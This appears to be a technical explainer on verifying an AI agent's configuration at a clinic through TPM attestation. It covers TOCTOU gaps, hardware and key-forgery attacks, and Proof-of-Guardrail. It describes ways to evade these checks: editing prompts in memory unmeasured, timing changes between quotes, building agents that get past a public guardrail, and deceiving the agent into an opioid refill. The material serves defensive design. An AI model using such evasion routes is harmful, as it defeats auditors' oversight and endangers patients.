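A formal proof shows that an attacker who controls all the host software can't pass off one location as another. The proof assumes that the provider issues certificates honestly and that nobody tampers with the hardware. In the weaker version, for ordinary cloud customers, the provider also runs the vTPM, so the result depends on the provider operating it properly. The whole exchange takes about 0.6 seconds. Of the five cloud providers surveyed, only Google offered everything that both versions need.

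Sakurai proposes a simpler method, in which the organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier, and the verifier compares the certified identifier with the one in the processor's evidence. In Sakurai's tests this added about five milliseconds. The method needs no TPM, but unlike DCEA it doesn't measure the host software. It also wouldn't help if the clinic signed the certificate for its own server, since the auditor would learn only that the clinic claims to own it.

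For a server on the clinic's premises, Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify the hardware, with a tamper-evident enclosure and records from intrusion sensors. The authority would have to inspect the server in person, and the auditor would have to trust that inspection.

### Old measurements under a new signature

A quote signed ten seconds ago may report a prompt that the launcher hashed six weeks ago. Security researchers use the term time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU, for the general problem of something changing after the check and before anybody relies on the result.

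De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, define it as a game between a verifier and an attacker:

1. The verifier chooses a starting time t₀.
2. The attacker gets full control of the device's software and may request attestations at will.
3. At a later time t₁, the verifier sends a challenge.
4. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts the answer even though the program memory differed from the approved contents M at some moment between t₀ and t₁.

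A scheme is secure against time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) attacks if no realistic attacker has more than a negligible chance of hiding a temporary change from the verifier. Ordinary attestation fails this test because the attacker can install a bad program, use it and restore the good one before answering. A PCR can reveal such a change if it passes through the launcher, because the register's value still reflects the bad version after the good one is restored. It does not reveal a change that somebody makes to the prompt directly in the agent's memory.

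The device could measure itself repeatedly, but malware can come and go between two measurements. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon work out the cost of closing that gap on a small microcontroller. Suppose the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles to get in, do its work and erase itself, and measuring 4 kilobytes of program memory takes 3.6 million. The application can then run for at most a million cycles between measurements, so its share of the processor is below

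1 / (1 + 3.6) ≈ 22%

The clinic's launcher could rehash a prompt of a few kilobytes every second, because each hash takes almost no time. Rehashing the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model every hour would take about 4 percent of each hour. In both cases, a change that is made and reversed between two checks can go undetected. The launcher also has to find the copy that the agent is actually using, and a modified agent could keep an approved prompt in one place and read a different one from another.

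De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon's solution, RATA, adds a hardware module that monitors every write to program memory. One version records the time of the latest change where software cannot alter it, and the attestation covers that record. The other version needs no clock. After a change, it stores the next authenticated challenge from the verifier, who can then identify the first request that followed the change. They built RATA for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory. It covers only program memory, and a system prompt loaded by a language-model program is data, so even a version of RATA built for servers would miss the edit that worries the auditor.

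On a server, the practical defence is an approved system that blocks logins and stops one program from writing to another's memory. That depends on the kernel staying intact after start-up, which Sasaki and colleagues assume and the quote does not prove. They also cite Ruffin and others, whose experiments on Keylime and IMA found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection, and false alarms after unexpected system updates.

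A supervised restart brings new measurements, but it also wipes out whatever was in memory before, including any evidence of an edit.

### Daily and hourly quotes

If the clinic changes its configuration after a quote and the launcher measures the change, the next quote will show the change unless a restart has cleared it from the register. In that case, the reset counts in the quote will show the restart.

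Let T be the time between quotes. If a change comes u hours after the last quote, the auditor learns of it T − u hours later. The delay is therefore at most T. For a change at a random moment, the average is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − u) du = T/2

An unapproved prompt would run undetected for an average of 12 hours with daily quotes and 30 minutes with hourly quotes. If the agent handles 200 refill requests spread evenly over the day, it would handle about 100 of them using the unapproved prompt before a daily check, or about four before an hourly check.

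| What happens | Daily quotes | Hourly quotes |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher loads an unapproved prompt | The auditor learns within 24 hours, on average after 12 | The auditor learns within 60 minutes, on average after 30 |
| The launcher loads it, then restores the approved prompt ten minutes later | The next log contains both changes | The next log contains both changes |
| The clinic restarts with an edited prompt and restarts again three hours later with the approved one | resetCount rises by two, with a one in eight chance that a quote also shows the edited prompt | resetCount rises, and three quotes fall due while the edited prompt runs |
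| Somebody edits the prompt in memory and nothing measures it | The auditor never learns | The auditor never learns |

The third row shows why hourly checks are useful even though a daily check already reveals the restarts. The clinic can blame a higher resetCount on a power cut, but a quote taken during those three hours shows the prompt itself. The clinic could refuse to answer then, so the auditor has to treat a missing answer as a failed check.

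The one-in-eight chance holds only if the clinic doesn't know when the daily quote is due. With a fixed schedule, it could run the edited prompt between checks and switch back before each one. The auditor can instead check at a random moment within each hour. Two checks may then be almost two hours apart, and the average delay rises from 30 minutes to 35, but this small increase is worthwhile because the clinic can't plan around the checks.

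Quoting also takes little of the TPM's time. At 0.55 seconds each, 24 quotes a day take about 13 seconds, and a quote every minute would take about 13 minutes a day.

Rezabek and colleagues point out that frequent attestation is feasible, and write that changes to firmware or the hypervisor after launch show up when the verifier asks again. That holds if a new launch or some running program measures the change. If an attacker altered the hypervisor in memory and nothing measured the change, the registers would stay the same however often the verifier asked.

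### The TPM and the hardware around it

Everything so far assumes that the TPM is trustworthy. The Trusted Computing Group's root of trust for reporting includes not only the chip but also its connection to the motherboard and the path between the processor and the TPM. A separate TPM chip cannot check whether a measurement sent over that path describes software that really ran. Someone who opens the case and interferes with the connection may be able to get genuine signatures on a false record of what ran.

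This gap is awkward for the clinic's auditor because the suspect owns the building. A locked cabinet, numbered seals and an unannounced visit to compare the serial number make an attack harder. They would probably stop a careless administrator, but are less likely to stop a determined one with months to prepare.

Moving to a TEE does not remove the problem. Besides the TEE.fail attack, Sakurai describes Battering RAM, which also places a device between the processor and its memory modules. Both attacks exploit the fact that current TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same bytes. A real fix needs new hardware, which Sakurai does not expect soon, so for now it matters who guards the machine.

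Attackers have been able to exploit some TPM flaws without opening the machine. Sakurai cites TPM-Fail, a 2020 attack that recovered a TPM's private key by measuring how long the TPM took to sign. An attacker with the clinic's AK could forge a quote for any nonce. The Trusted Computing Group warns that its reference code probably still contains errors despite extensive testing, and that some of them could be exploitable.

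The auditor can check the quote's firmwareVersion against known flaws and require an update if one applies, but this check misses flaws that nobody has reported. If a known flaw could have exposed keys, the clinic also needs a new AK, which the auditor has to enrol, because an update does not make a stolen key secret again.

A vTPM outside the protected virtual machine is weaker still, because whoever controls the host can use the vTPM's keys to forge quotes. A host can also duplicate those keys by accident if it starts two virtual machines from one snapshot that already contains an AK. Both then sign quotes with the same key, and the auditor can't tell them apart. Rezabek and colleagues propose a public register of AKs that a verifier could check for duplicates. This would expose a cloned key that was registered twice, but not a copy that was never registered.

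Sokolov excludes compromised TPMs, physical attacks and a colluding verifier from the threat model for the agent experiments. Sokolov also writes that attaching agent records to hardware evidence moves the trust assumptions elsewhere without removing them. The move is still worthwhile for the clinic, because forging a hardware TPM's evidence requires a known flaw or skilled work on the machine, whereas an administrator can change a line in a prompt in a minute.

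### An approved agent can still do the wrong thing

Suppose none of this has gone wrong and the approved agent is handling patients' requests. A patient writes that the doctor has already agreed to the opioid refill, and the model sends the order based on that claim. The weights, prompt and tool list are still the ones the auditor approved, and PCR 14 still holds R₃.

The Trusted Computing Group defines trust as an expectation of behaviour, which is different from trustworthiness. People expect a thief to behave like a thief, but that does not make the thief trustworthy. Even the expectation is loose for a language model, because nobody can tell from the weights how it will answer a new message. The model may also have had a hidden fault before anybody hashed it, which Sokolov leaves out of scope too. In that case, a matching hash would show only that the model is unchanged and still has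 the fault.

One response is to attest the guardrail that checks the agent's behaviour. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address developers who advertise a guardrail and then skip it or run an altered version. Their design lets a user check this without seeing the developer's private agent:

1. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a public wrapper program, which controls the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls.
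2. A TEE loads the wrapper and measures it.
3. The wrapper loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
4. For an input x, the agent produces a response r under the guardrail's control.
5. The TEE signs a document containing the measurement and Hash(x, r).
6. The user calculates the expected measurement from the public code and checks it, the hash and the signature.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as the model and an AWS Nitro Enclave as the TEE. They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Loki checks factual claims by searching the web. Verification caught all ten attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 attempts to alter the signed document, and all 100 attempts to alter the response. These trials show that the checking works, but none of them tried to fool the guardrail.

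| Task | Time in the enclave | Time without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Response, safety questions | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Response, factual questions | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |

Signing a document took another 0.1 seconds and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Jin and colleagues report an average increase of 34 percent, but the mean of these four rows is about 30 percent (the two safety rows alone average 34). Neither figure is precise, because the times varied a great deal between requests. The enclave has to keep its whole system in memory, so it needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. A small developer may care more about paying 18 times as much than about half a second of delay.

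Jin and colleagues warn that proving the guardrail ran does not prove the agent is safe, and they say developers should not advertise it as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54 percent of unsafe content. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can study it and build an agent that gets past it. Their example is a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with misleading advice. The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper and run commands inside the enclave, so they recommend that developers add only prompts there, not executable code.

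Users also have to decide for themselves whether to trust outside services. This matters because the experiments called both GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard over the internet. The enclave's measurement covered the code that sent text to Llama Guard but not the model weights used to evaluate it, and the same limit applies to any hosted model.

The design has no separate nonce from the user. If the signed hash covers x, a user can get the same effect by adding a random string to the question. But in the version that Jin and colleagues deployed as a chat skill, the hash covers only the response, so a developer could reuse an old "Yes, that is safe" and its valid document to answer a different question.

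Both methods are useful because they prevent some of the operator's easiest lies. Without evidence, a developer can claim to run a guardrail but skip it to save money. With Proof-of-Guardrail, the developer has to run the guardrail and find a way past it. The clinic's quote likewise makes it hard to pass off an edited prompt as the approved one. If a patient is harmed, a quote from that hour and the matching log also help an investigator decide whether to look at the clinic's administration or at the configuration the auditor approved.

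Evidence about behaviour has to come from tests, and a hash can identify the configuration they covered. Jin and colleagues mention attestable audits, an earlier design that proves the model a user is talking to has passed a given audit. The clinic's auditor could do something similar by hand, testing the agent before approval and storing the results with R₃.

Suppose the agent correctly refers all 300 test requests for opioids to a doctor. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 1 percent. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the agent fails on fewer than one in a hundred such requests. At ten opioid requests a day, that still allows a wrong order every ten days. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test ones, but a patient trying to deceive the agent will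 deliberately make requests that differ from them.
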